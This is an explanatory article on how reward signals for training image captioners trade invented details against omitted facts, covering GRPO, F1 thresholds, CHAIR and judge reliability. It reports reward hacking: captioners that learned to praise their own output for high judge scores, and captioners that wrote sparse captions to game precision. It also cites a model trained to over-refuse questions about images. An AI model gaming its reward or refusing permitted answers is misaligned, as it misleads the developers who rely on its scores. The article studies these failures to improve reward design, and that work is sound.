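# Reward hacking in caption reinforcement learning: how a single score trades invented details against missing facts

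## Caption training and the two ways a caption can be wrong

Image captioning means describing a picture in words. Most current captioners are vision-language models, neural networks that take in images and text and produce text, and they often write a paragraph or more per image. Developers now train many of them by reinforcement learning. The captioner writes several descriptions of an image, a second model, the judge, scores each one, and training makes the captioner more likely to produce descriptions like the high-scoring ones. A caption can contain a hallucination, which is a claim the image does not support, or leave out a salient fact that anyone looking at the image would notice. One overall score covers both errors, so the score can rise because the captioner invents less or only because it writes less.

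### What long captions are for

Most long captions end up as training data. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gives two main uses for them: pretraining vision-language models, which learn from captions how words correspond to what is in an image, and training text-to-image generators. An invented object is a wrong label in that data, and an omitted object is a missing label. Caption quality matters a good deal. Captions from the study's own 3-billion-parameter captioner produced stronger pretrained models than captions from OpenAI's much larger GPT-4V.

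Blind and visually impaired people also use automatic captions, and they disagree about which error is worse. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2017 study of how visually impaired people react to machine-written captions, in which some preferred coverage and others preferred correctness. So probably no single weighting of the two errors would suit every reader.

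Writing long captions by hand is expensive, so developers usually have a strong model write them and fine-tune a smaller model to imitate them. Huang and colleagues argue that the smaller model then copies the stronger model's style and loses some of its earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning avoids imitation, but it needs a way to tell good output from bad. A simple program can check an answer in mathematics or programming, but not a paragraph about a photograph, so developers use a judge.

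### A caption as a bundle of claims

The sentence "three chairs stand under a red awning" contains at least four claims: there are chairs, there are three of them, the awning is red, and the chairs are under it. Each can be true or false regardless of the others, and a person with the image can check each one separately. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a caption-training method built on this observation, treats a long caption as a collection of local claims about objects, attributes, counts, spatial relations, written text, identities and fine details of the scene.

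A long caption makes many claims, so a verdict of "right" or "wrong" on the whole caption is nearly useless. If a captioner got each claim right 95% of the time, with independent errors, a caption of 12 claims would be free of error only 54% of the time. Real captioners can do much worse when they write at length. In *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked a model called InstructBLIP for short and detailed captions of the same test images. The share of captions that named an object not in the image rose from 3% with one short prompt to 61% with one detailed prompt. Longer captions offer more chances for error, but that explains only part of the rise, because the share of mentioned objects that were absent also rose, from 2.4% to 27%. A second model, mPLUG-Owl, was already unreliable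 in short captions, and its share of absent objects rose only from 23% to 26%.

To make the two errors measurable, suppose a photograph of a café terrace has 20 salient facts, and a caption of it makes 12 claims. Nine claims are correct, and all nine are among the 20 facts. The other three are hallucinations, one of them a bicycle that is not in the picture. Three numbers describe this caption:

- Precision is the share of the caption's claims that are correct: 9 / 12 = 0.75.
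- Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the share of the salient facts that the caption contains: 9 / 20 = 0.45.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.45 / (0.75 + 0.45) = 0.5625.

The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number than the ordinary average (0.60 here) is, so a captioner cannot make up for very poor coverage with perfect precision. The example assumes that all nine correct claims are among the 20 facts, which keeps the arithmetic simple. In practice, a caption may also contain a true but trivial claim, such as one about a crack in the pavement, which raises precision but not coverage. Some mistakes lower both precision and coverage. If the caption calls the red awning green, that claim is wrong, and the awning's true colour is also one of the 11 missing facts.

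A grader can measure precision using only the caption and the image, but to measure coverage, someone must first decide which details were worth mentioning and list them.

### One training step

The simplest way to rate the café caption is to give a judge the caption and the photograph and ask for a score. *ClaimDiff-RL* includes this method as a baseline. The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scores each caption from 0 to 10, and the training code rescales the score to between 0 and 1. In one version, the judge also gets a reference caption, a second description of the same image. Both versions produce a holistic scalar reward, which is one number for the whole caption with no list of errors. A 7 for the café caption could reflect its three invented details, its 11 missing facts, or a mix of these and the judge's taste in prose.

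Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method for turning such scores into training. *ClaimDiff-RL* and *RubiCap* use it, and so does *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), a study of where in a long caption the errors fall. A step begins with the captioner writing several captions of one image, often eight. These samples are called rollouts. The judge scores each, and the training code subtracts the group's mean score. What remains is the rollout's advantage, a measure of how much better it did than its siblings. Most versions also divide by the group's standard deviation. With invented scores for eight captions of the café, the café caption from above being the sixth, the calculation looks like this:

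| Rollout | Score | Minus the mean (0.6) | Divided by the standard deviation (0.122) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −1.63 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 (12 claims, 9 correct) | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.82 |
| 7 | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.82 |
| 8 | 0.8 | +0.2 | +1.63 |

The update then adjusts the captioner's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, each in proportion to its advantage. A clipping rule limits the change: once a good caption's probability has risen by more than a set fraction since the captioner wrote it, raising it further doesn't improve the training objective in that step, and neither does lowering a bad caption's probability beyond a similar limit. Some versions, including the one in *Where Do Long Captions Fail?*, add a KL penalty, which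 grows as the captioner drifts away from a fixed earlier copy of itself.

The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the captioner learns only from score differences within the group. If all eight captions receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the captioner learns nothing from that image.

GRPO gives every token of a rollout (a word or piece of a word) the same advantage, which is its most important property for captions. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive this in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The reward arrives only once the text is complete, so the total reward still to come is the same at the first token as at the last. The group mean, which GRPO subtracts as a baseline, is also the same at every position. Their experiments used mathematics problems, but the derivation does not depend on the subject, so it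 also applies to captions. In the table, the sixth rollout has an advantage of +0.82, so the update reinforces its three false claims as strongly as its nine true ones.

Training can still separate good claims from bad ones, but only by comparing rollouts. Suppose the imaginary bicycle also appears in rollouts 1, 2 and 3. Its four appearances have advantages of −0.2, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.1 before the division, so overall the update makes the bicycle less likely. The update would equally reduce the likelihood of a true claim about the awning that appeared in the same four captions. Such coincidences should tend to cancel over thousands of images, provided the judge gives lower scores to captions with invented details. *SD-GRPO* (2026), one exception to the uniform rule, computes a separate advantage for each segment of a long output. For captions of scientific figures, where the segments share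 context, it averages each segment's advantage with that of the whole caption.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how far apart the scores are. If the eight scores were ten times closer together, between 0.58 and 0.62, the last column of the table would be the same, and differences that may only be noise in the judge would affect the update as much as the larger differences do now. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified this bias and a second one, which comes from averaging the loss over the length of each response. A below-average caption of 400 tokens gets half the penalty per token of an equally bad caption of 200, which favours long bad captions. A variant named Dr. GRPO removes both biases. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, it still subtracts the mean, but it drops the division and corrects the length averaging.

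### Reward hacking

This procedure takes the image into account only through the score. If a change in the captions raises the score without making them better descriptions, GRPO will reinforce it just as it would a real improvement. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving the improvement it was meant to represent.

Huang and colleagues trained captioners with a 7-billion-parameter judge that compared each caption with a reference and scored it from 0 to 10. The two smaller captioners eventually learned to praise their own output, and received high rewards for text that hardly described the image. When a different judge compared captions in pairs, the 3-billion-parameter version won only 7.8% of the time against the same model before training; a model that had learned nothing would win about half. This crude failure is easy to notice after reading a few captions,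 but a captioner that stays fluent and accurate while leaving more out is harder to catch.

### History: CIDEr and self-critical training

Researchers were training captioners on automatic scores well before models could judge a caption. In *CIDEr*, Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) proposed scoring a caption by its similarity to sentences people had written about the same image. The metric reduces words to their stems and breaks each sentence into runs of one to four words. It gives less weight to runs that are common across the dataset, since these carry little information, and then averages the similarity between the caption and each human sentence. It does not use the image. Self-critical sequence training, introduced in 2017, used such metrics as a reward. It sampled a caption, computed its CIDEr score, and subtracted the score of the caption the model would have produced in normal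 use. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score for the same purpose. Self-critical training raised CIDEr scores considerably.

A year later Rohrbach and colleagues checked whether the captions had become more truthful. They introduced CHAIR, a measure that detects objects a caption mentions but the image lacks, and used it to compare ordinary training with self-critical training on CIDEr in five captioners. All five scored higher on CIDEr with self-critical training, but the share of captions with a hallucinated object rose in three of them, most sharply in a model called TopDown, from 8.4% to 13.6%. The share stayed at 17.7% in the fourth and fell from 15.4% to 14.4% in the fifth. The researchers suggest that CIDEr penalizes invented objects too lightly. In one of their examples, the image showed a bed and no cat, but "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room" scored 69.7 on CIDEr and "A bed with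 a blanket and a pillow on it" scored 52.5.

### What CHAIR counts

CHAIR is still in wide use, so its exact rule matters. It covers 80 kinds of object from COCO, a large public set of annotated photographs. A program finds the object words in a caption and maps synonyms to the 80 categories ("player" becomes "person"), with a special rule so that a hot dog does not count as a dog. An object is present if it appears either in the dataset's object labels or in the human captions of the image. Rohrbach and colleagues needed both sources, because annotators label dining tables but not coffee tables, while people writing captions skip many objects; with either source alone, the measure reported too many hallucinations. There are two versions:

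- CHAIRi is the number of hallucinated objects divided by the number of all objects mentioned.
- CHAIRs is the number of sentences with at least one hallucinated object divided by the number of all sentences. For long captions, researchers usually count whole captions instead of sentences.

Subtracting CHAIRi from 1 gives precision for objects only. It misses errors in color or number, such as calling a red awning green or counting four chairs as three, and it doesn't penalize a caption for leaving things out. Rohrbach and colleagues called for further measures that would include missed salient objects, and later evaluations such as *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) report object recall next to CHAIR for this reason. Ignoring omissions becomes a serious problem once CHAIR is the reward. When Nguyen and colleagues trained InstructBLIP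 on CHAIR alone, object precision rose from 72.9% to 93.7%, but the share of objects in the image that the captions mentioned fell from 71.3% to 20.6%.

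## Why a single score can reward saying less

Training on CHAIR made captions sparse because CHAIR measures precision, which a doubtful claim usually lowers. We can examine other rewards the same way, by working out when one more claim raises the expected score. Let p be the probability that the claim is correct. The captioner does not calculate p, which in practice is how often claims of that sort, such as those about small objects in the background, are right. GRPO makes such claims more common if captions containing them score higher on average, and rarer if they score lower.

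### When one more claim pays

A caption with c correct claims out of n has precision c/n. Adding a claim that is correct with probability p changes the expected precision to (c + p)/(n + 1), which is higher than c/n exactly when p is greater than c/n. The café caption has 9 correct claims out of 12, so a new claim raises its expected precision only if it has more than a 75% chance of being correct. At p = 0.7 the expected precision falls from 0.75 to 9.7/13 ≈ 0.746, and at p = 0.8 it rises to 9.8/13 ≈ 0.754.

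This bar rises as precision improves. Suppose six of the café caption's claims each have a 95% chance of being right and the other six each have a 55% chance, which gives nine correct claims on average. Dropping the six doubtful claims raises expected precision from 0.75 to 0.95 and cuts expected coverage from 0.45 to 0.285. After that, even a claim with a 90% chance of being right lowers the reward. Repeating this process eventually leaves only the caption's surest claim. In *BalCapRL*, a caption-training method from Apple, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can raise precision in this way, by shortening its captions and omitting key information, and can also raise recall by writing overlong ones.

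A reward can instead add *a* points for each correct claim and subtract *b* points for each wrong one. A new claim that is correct with probability *p* then adds *ap* − *b*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when *p* exceeds *b*/(*a* + *b*), regardless of the other claims in the caption. This threshold is 0.5 when *a* and *b* are equal and 0.75 when *b* is three times *a*.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for question answering, where a model can decline to answer and score zero. Leaving a claim out of a caption is equivalent to declining. The researchers caution that the threshold describes an ideal learner, and their experiments show that a real one can be far from it. They trained a model with penalties that varied with a confidence target in the prompt. Under ordinary GRPO, the model declined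 about equally often whatever the target. Most groups of rollouts contained only one or two distinct rewards, and when there are two, GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between them. After the researchers dropped the division and rescaled the rewards to keep training stable, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of declined questions from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the rest from about 68% to 81%. Groups of long captions usually contain more than two distinct scores, so the ratio of b to a still affects which caption ranks higher, but a group whose captions differ in only one claim would have the same problem.

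The threshold for adding a claim is much lower under F1. If each correct claim covers a different salient fact and the image has m such facts, F1 equals 2c/(n + m), which is 18/32 = 0.5625 for the café caption. One more claim changes the expected value to 2(c + p)/(n + m + 1). This is higher when p exceeds c/(n + m), which is half the current F1, or about 0.28 here. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold cannot exceed 0.5. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved the general result for classifiers in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*.

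So F1 can reward guessing. Adding ten claims to the café caption, each with a 30% chance of being right, would raise expected F1 slightly, from 0.5625 to 0.571, but lower expected precision from 0.75 to 0.545. Lipton and colleagues also show that a classifier with no information about its examples gets its best F1 by labelling them all positive. The low bar applies only if a correct claim also covers a new salient fact. A claim about a crack in the pavement can improve precision but not coverage, so it needs about a 76% chance of being right to raise expected F1.

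The table shows what happens when the café caption gains a claim that has a 60% chance of being right and would cover a new fact:

| Reward | The claim pays if p exceeds | Score before | Expected score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.738 |
| +1 correct, −1 wrong | 0.5 | 6 | 6.2 |
| +1 correct, −3 wrong | 0.75 | 0 | −0.6 |
| F1 | 0.28 | 0.5625 | 0.582 |

Two of these rewards would train the captioner to include the claim and two would train it to omit it, even though the image and the captioner's visual ability are the same in each case.

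### The exchange rate inside every score

At the break-even threshold p, a claim's expected gain equals its expected loss, so one wrong claim lowers the score as much as p/(1 − p) correct claims raise it. For the café caption, that is three correct claims under precision, one under equal stakes and about 0.4 under F1. If the captioner withholds a correct claim about a salient fact, that fact is missing from the caption, so the ratio also shows how many missing facts are equivalent to one invented detail.

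Every scalar reward sets an exchange rate between invented details and missing facts, whether or not its designer chose one, because it has to rank captions with more of one against captions with more of the other. The rate can be extreme. A reward for coverage alone doesn't penalize inventions at all. Under a reward for precision, adding one invention to an error-free caption lowers its score, and no number of further true claims can fully restore it.

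Here are two captions of the café terrace, which has 20 salient facts. The apron, the dog and the bicycle are inventions.

| Caption | Correct | Wrong | Missing | Score if a wrong claim costs 1 | Costs 2 | Costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Three wooden chairs stand under a red awning outside a café." | 6 | 0 | 14 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| "Three wooden chairs and a table stand under a red awning outside a café. A waiter in an apron carries a tray past a menu board, a dog and a bicycle." | 9 | 3 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 7.5 |

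If a correct claim adds 1 point and a wrong claim subtracts 1, both captions score 6. In a GRPO group they would get the same advantage, and anyone reading the training log would see two equally good captions. Training favors the short caption if a wrong claim subtracts 2 points, and the long one if it subtracts 0.5.

With a points-based reward, the designer can at least see how errors are weighted and change the weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), on training language models with lists of criteria, calls it "explicit aggregation" when separate verdicts are summed with stated weights, and "implicit aggregation" when a judge is given all the criteria and returns one number. According to the paper, the implicit method has the advantage that nobody has to tune the weights by hand. But the judge still weighs the criteria somehow, and it does so inside a neural network, where the designer can't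 directly see or change the weights.

Those hidden weights can differ greatly. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried two vision-language models as judges of whole captions. One favored very short captions and the other very long ones, though no one had chosen either preference.

Researchers cannot tell from a single score how a holistic judge weighs invented details against missing facts, but they can estimate its weights from many verdicts. *JudgeProfile* (2026) does this for judges of text, using 87 attributes of the answers. One judge, Gemma-3-27B, gave empathy more weight than correctness. Setting the weights through the prompt looks harder. For another judge, Qwen3.5-4B, a rubric of six attributes raised accuracy from 63.8% to 66.8%, but the similarity between its weights and the target weights fell from 58.9% to 54.2%. This result comes from one small judge of text, and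 a large judge of captions may follow instructions better. Still, a judge may not apply the weights that a designer specifies in the prompt.

### What a published holistic prompt rewards

The holistic prompt used as a baseline in *ClaimDiff-RL* is a careful one. It lists five grounds for a score from 0 to 10:

1. factual correctness;
2. "Coverage of salient image content";
3. accuracy in the details, such as attributes, numbers, positions, written text and identities;
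4. the absence of invented objects, properties and relations;
5. clear, specific wording that is neither vague nor repetitive.

The rules that follow include "Penalize hallucination more than omission." The judge should also penalize strategic hedging and should not reward length or flowery style for its own sake. It returns a whole-number score and a one-sentence rationale.

Coverage is on the list, but three of the five grounds concern correctness, and an invented bicycle counts against a caption under at least two of them, the first and the fourth. The rule about hallucination adds to this imbalance by penalizing an invention more than a missing fact, without specifying how much more. Suppose the penalty is h for an invention and m for a missing fact, and a claim about a salient fact has probability p of being true. The claim is worth stating when the expected penalty for leaving it out,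 mp, exceeds the expected penalty for including it, h(1 − p). That requires p to be greater than h/(h + m). Because h is larger than m under the rule, this threshold is above one half, so some claims that are more likely true than false are better left out. The threshold is 0.52 if h is 1.1 times m, and 0.91 if h is ten times m.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests for language models state a confidence threshold in each question's instructions, along with the penalty that makes that threshold the right one. It argues that without a stated threshold, there is an inherent trade-off and no single model is best, apart from one that is always right. The holistic caption prompt does not state the threshold for either the captioner or the judge.

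How heavily a score penalizes inventions relative to omissions also depends on what the judge notices. The judge can check an invented bicycle because the caption mentions it, but to notice a missing menu board, it has to find the board in the image and then see that the caption lacks it. Suppose a score is meant to penalize one invention as much as two omissions. If the judge catches every invention but only half of the omissions, one invention is effectively penalized as much as four omissions. *ClaimDiff-RL* provides some evidence that judges overlook omissions in this way. When a judge looked for errors in one captioner's output, it found 0.80 missing facts per caption with a human reference caption and 0.44 without one. It also found fewer hallucinations without the reference (0.97, compared with 1.52), so the relative penalty changed less than the missing-fact figures alone suggest.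 The two diagnostic prompts also differed in wording.

Rounding to one of only eleven possible scores probably matters as well. One missing detail in a long caption may not change the score, while one obvious invented detail may well lower it by a point.

### Is under-captioning reward hacking?

A captioner trained with such a prompt may learn to write short, safe captions. There is a good case that this is not reward hacking. The prompt tells the judge to treat inventions as worse than omissions, and the captioner sometimes misreads images, so leaving out doubtful details is the right response. The judge may have scored every caption correctly, whereas the captioners that praised their own output got scores they didn't deserve. On this view, the fault lies in how heavily the designers penalized inventions relative to omissions. Even that may not be a fault for readers who prefer correctness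 to coverage, as some blind users do.

The argument for calling this reward hacking is that the designers wanted better descriptions and listed coverage as part of that. If the score rises while coverage falls, part of the rise doesn't reflect the improvement they wanted. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applies the term in the same way to rubric rewards for text, where a model can learn to make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones because the criteria are combined in a weighted sum.

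Under the standard formal definition, a reward can be hackable even if no one fools the judge. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) compares a true reward with a proxy, the reward used in training. The pair is hackable if the two rewards rank some two policies (here, two versions of the captioner) in opposite orders. Suppose the true value of a caption is +1 per correct claim and −1 per wrong one, but the training reward is +1 per correct claim and −3 per wrong one. A captioner that reliably produces 10 correct claims and 3 wrong ones has a true value of 7 and a training reward of 1. One that produces 6 correct claims and no wrong ones gets 6 on both. The training reward ranks the second captioner higher although the first is better, so the pair is hackable.

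Skalse and colleagues give an example with the same structure. A robot can clean three rooms, worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner, but the proxy values each at 1. Cleaning the first two rooms therefore scores higher than cleaning only the third (2 versus 1), although the owner would rather have the third clean (3 versus 2.5). The proxy counts every room but gives them the wrong weights. If the third room is worth 2 instead of 3, the conflict disappears, so wrong weights can be harmless when there are few choices. A captioner has many more choices, because training can shift its probabilities by tiny amounts. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all such probabilistic policies are available, a proxy is safe only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value. By that standard, almost any error in the relative weights of invented details and missing facts makes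 a caption reward hackable, but that is weak evidence that a particular training run went wrong.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which is more useful here. Under this definition, a proxy that initially correlates with the true reward is hackable if the policy that scores best on the proxy scores worse on the true reward than a reference policy does. If the reference is the captioner before training, sparse captions would count as hacking only if the loss of coverage outweighed the gain in accuracy. To decide that, someone has to specify how much weight the true reward gives to coverage and to accuracy.

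Theory predicts a loss of coverage more firmly when the reward leaves coverage out altogether. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person values, a constraint that forces trade-offs between them, and a proxy that includes only some of them. It proves that if optimization settles at some point, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the optimizer could trade a little of it for more of something the proxy rewards. Under a precision reward, the missing attribute is coverage. Object coverage under CHAIR moved in the predicted direction, falling but staying well above zero.

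Their stronger theorem, under which the person can end up arbitrarily badly off, requires attributes that can fall without limit. Coverage cannot go below zero, so the worst case here is a useless caption. The theorems also do not apply to the holistic prompt, because it mentions coverage. But naming every attribute does not guarantee a good outcome. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the framework to agents that care about all the same attributes as people, and finds conditions under which optimizing the agents' values still ends catastrophically.

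A simple test for this behavior is whether the reward rises during training while a count of missing facts, measured independently of the reward, gets worse. *ClaimDiff-RL* reports this pattern for its holistic baselines. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for a similar divergence in models that decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images. One of its rewards strongly favored refusal, and a 2-billion-parameter model trained on it refused too much. The model's reward climbed while a stronger judge rated its answers, on average, 0.98 points lower on a ten-point scale than answers from the same model before reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues call this both hacking and a flaw in reward design, and the two descriptions are compatible.

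They also look at the outputs whose reward went up, to check whether training caused the failures or merely left old ones in place. If failures are more common among those outputs than among all outputs, training has been rewarding the failures. For captions, one could measure how often missing facts increased on the images where the trained captioner outscored its starting version, and compare that with the rate over all images.

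The separate counts also show how many facts the captioner left out for each hallucination it avoided. If hallucinations fall by one per caption and missing facts rise by four, a designer who would have accepted at most two omissions per avoided hallucination needs to change the reward. To find out why the reward allowed this, the designer could give the judge a list of the missing facts and have it score the captions again. If the scores hardly change, the judge gives omissions too little weight, and the designer needs to adjust the weights. If the scores drop sharply, the judge had missed the omissions and needs help finding them.

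## Counting invented claims and missing facts separately

*ClaimDiff-RL* includes a test that counts invented claims and missing facts separately. Its developers chose 160 images from public benchmarks, balanced across domains, and paired each with a human-written caption. They fixed the set before evaluating any captioner. Every captioner gets the same instruction to describe the image in detail in 200 to 300 words. A judge, Gemini 3 Pro, then receives the image, the human caption and the captioner's caption.

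### The procedure

The judge first compares the two captions and lists their differences. A difference can be a contradiction (the captioner's claim conflicts with the human caption), extra information (the captioner mentions something that the human caption does not) or a missing fact (the human caption mentions something that the captioner left out). The judge then checks each contradiction and piece of extra information against the image and labels the captioner's claim verified, false or, if the image is not enough to decide, ambiguous. A fixed rule turns these labels into counts.

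Suppose a person describes a photograph of a café terrace: "Three wooden chairs stand under a red awning outside a café. The door is shut. A waiter carries two coffees past a menu board." The captioner writes: "Four wooden chairs and a table stand under a red awning outside a café. The door is open. A waiter carries two teas, and a bicycle leans against the wall. It is early morning." The photograph shows three chairs, a table, an open door and no bicycle. You can't tell from it what is in the cups or what time it is.

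| Type of difference | Check against the image | Counts as | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | False | Hallucination | Four chairs |
| Contradiction | Verified | Nothing | The door is open |
| Contradiction | Ambiguous | Nothing | Two teas |
| Extra information | False | Hallucination | A bicycle |
| Extra information | Verified | Nothing | A table |
| Extra information | Ambiguous | Nothing | Early morning |
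| Missing fact | None | Missing fact | The menu board |

The caption has two hallucinations and one missing fact. A judge that treated the human caption as complete and correct would have counted six false claims, including the open door, which the captioner got right and the human writer got wrong.

The benchmark does not count ambiguous claims, so its hallucination figure is conservative. For example, the captioner could not see into the cups and guessed that they held tea. The image does not support that guess, but the benchmark does not penalize it. A captioner that stopped inventing objects and started guessing at details a photograph cannot confirm or rule out would therefore look more truthful than it is.

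The human caption gets no such check when missing facts are counted. If the person who wrote it had imagined the menu board, leaving it out would still count against the captioner. Wrong details also count only once. "Four chairs" counts as a hallucination, but the true number of chairs is not also counted as a missing fact, even though such a mistake lowers both precision and coverage.

The two results for a captioner are plain averages over the N = 160 images, where Hallᵢ and Missᵢ are the counts for image i:

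- mean hallucinations = (Hall₁ + … + Hall_N) / N
- mean missing facts = (Miss₁ + … + Miss_N) / N

The developers don't divide the false-claim count or the missing-fact count by caption length. They wanted a wordy caption with more false claims to do worse even if its error rate per word is low, and they rely on the missing-fact count to stop very short captions from looking good. The average counts therefore don't measure precision or coverage. Two false claims among ten give the same count as two among forty, and correct extra details such as the table improve neither average. Calculating precision would also require counting all the claims in each caption.

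### Deciding what was worth mentioning

Omissions are harder to count than hallucinations because someone first has to list what the caption should have said, and that list could go on indefinitely. A chair has legs, the legs have scratches, and each scratch has a shape. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *What Is a Good Caption?*, call it "extremely hard" to annotate every object in an image, since people can divide objects into ever finer categories. Using a human caption as the reference limits the list to what one person chose to write down. Someone else might have left out the menu board, and the captioner in the example would then have had no missing facts.

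The judge can also write the list itself, as it did in the no-reference test mentioned earlier, which used one of the trained captioners and the same 160 images. With no human caption to compare against, the judge's instructions were to split the caption into single claims and check each one, then write a short checklist of clear, important facts and mark those the caption lacked.

| | With the human caption | Without it |
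|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations per image | 1.52 | 0.97 |
| Missing facts per image | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Images with a hallucination | 111 of 160 | 77 of 160 |

The fall in missing facts is unsurprising, since the judge had to detect each omission without help and its instructions were not to penalize missing background details.

The drop of more than a third in hallucinations is odder, since the judge had the same image and an explicit instruction to check every claim. The developers think that a reference caption shows the judge where to look. If a person wrote "three chairs", the judge has a reason to count the chairs again. The reference may also sway the judge in doubtful cases, which would make some of the additional hallucinations false alarms. The two totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Either way, counts made with and without a reference are not comparable, and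 a captioner with 0.97 hallucinations under one method may be no better than one with 1.52 under the other.

### How reliable the judge is

Three human experts checked about 300 hallucination and missing-fact labels that Gemini had given to about 100 captions, and agreed with 87% of the labels. Given the sample size, the true figure is probably between 83% and 91%. Because the experts checked only the errors Gemini reported, the audit measures how often a reported error is real. It doesn't measure how many errors Gemini overlooked, and the comparison above suggests that a judge can overlook a lot.

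The developers had a second judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, count errors in the same captions. The 480 captions came from the starting model and two versions of it trained with claim-level rewards. The developers compared the judges by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the captions in the same order from fewest errors to most, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.537 for hallucinations and 0.334 for missing facts. Without the human caption, it dropped to 0.377 and 0.284.

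These numbers are modest. If the two judges were equally good and made independent mistakes, a correlation of 0.334 would mean that only about a third of the variation in the missing-fact rankings came from a shared signal and the rest was noise. A verdict on a single caption is therefore weak evidence, particularly about omissions.

Agreement was also lower for the trained captioners than for the starting model:

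| Captions from | Hallucinations | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.651 | 0.372 |
| First trained version | 0.452 | 0.270 |
| Second trained version | 0.459 | 0.288 |

The developers say that training removed the obvious errors and that the remaining ones are subtle enough for judges to disagree about them. That is plausible, but there are at least two other explanations. If most captions have zero, one or two errors, a single disputed claim changes a caption's rank a great deal, so the correlation can fall even when the judges are as accurate as before. Or, because the captioner was trained against Gemini, it may now tend to make the mistakes that Gemini misses and GPT-5.2 catches, in which case part of the improvement that Gemini measures would not be real.

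### What 160 images can show

Averaging over many images removes much of the noise, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of the rest. With the human caption, the judge found no hallucinations in 49 of the 160 captions and a mean of 1.52 per caption. If hallucinations fell at random, only about 35 captions would have none, so hallucinations cluster, presumably on the harder images. A negative binomial, a standard distribution for clustered counts, matches both the mean and the 49 captions without hallucinations when its standard deviation is about 1.57. The standard error of the mean is then 1.57/√160 ≈ 0.12, and the 95% margin is about ±0.24.

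For the difference between two captioners in invented claims, the margin is about ±0.34 if their errors are unrelated. The real margin should be smaller, because both describe the same images and a difficult image is probably difficult for both. A correlation of 0.5 between their counts would reduce it to ±0.24. For missing facts, with a mean of 0.80 and similar clustering, the margin is about ±0.22 if errors are unrelated and about ±0.16 with a correlation of 0.5.

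A gap of 0.5 hallucinations per image is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of images, but a gap of 0.1 easily could be. *ClaimDiff-RL* reports 1.52 hallucinations per image for a captioner trained with a penalty on vague wording and 1.60 for one trained without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Anyone with the results for each image can improve on these estimates by computing the margin of error from the image-by-image differences between the two captioners' counts.

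The margins include the judge's random mistakes, because these add to the spread of the counts. They don't include variation between training runs, or any mistakes that the judge makes consistently. If Gemini caught two thirds of all hallucinations whoever wrote the caption, a true gap of 0.45 would show up as 0.30, and the better captioner would still have the lower count. The comparison can mislead if the catch rate differs between captioners. Suppose two captioners both make 2 hallucinations per image, and the judge catches 80% of the starting model's errors but only 60% of the trained model's subtler ones. The measured counts would be 1.6 and 1.2, which looks like a clear improvement, and testing on 16,000 images would only make it look more certain. The developers explain the falling agreement by saying that the remaining errors are subtler, which gives some reason to worry that the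 catch rates do differ.

### One model in four roles

The choice of judge makes such a consistent bias more likely. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the captions that the developers used to fine-tune their starting model, wrote the reference captions for reinforcement learning, scored the rollouts during training, and judged the final evaluation.

Suppose Gemini tends to misread worn lettering on menu boards as the name of some likely dish. Fine-tuning teaches the captioner the same error, and the training judge accepts it. In the evaluation, the human caption gives the correct name, so the judge lists a contradiction. But when the judge then checks the image, it misreads the lettering again and labels the captioner's claim verified. The human captions therefore do not fully protect the hallucination count from the circularity. They protect the missing-fact count better, because for that count the judge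 only has to compare two texts.

Comparisons between rewards in *ClaimDiff-RL* are more reliable than the absolute numbers, since the captioners mostly share a starting model and all share a training judge. But the evaluation resembles the claim-level reward more than the holistic one. In both the evaluation and the claim-level reward, Gemini lists differences from a reference caption and checks them against the image, while for the holistic reward it only gives a score. The check with GPT-5.2 doesn't address this problem, because it left out the captioners trained on a holistic score. A stronger check would have a judge from another developer rank all the captioners on both averages, and would have people search a sample of captions for errors that no judge had listed.

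### What other benchmarks count

Results on public benchmarks offer some independent evidence, but their counting rules differ from this one and from each other.

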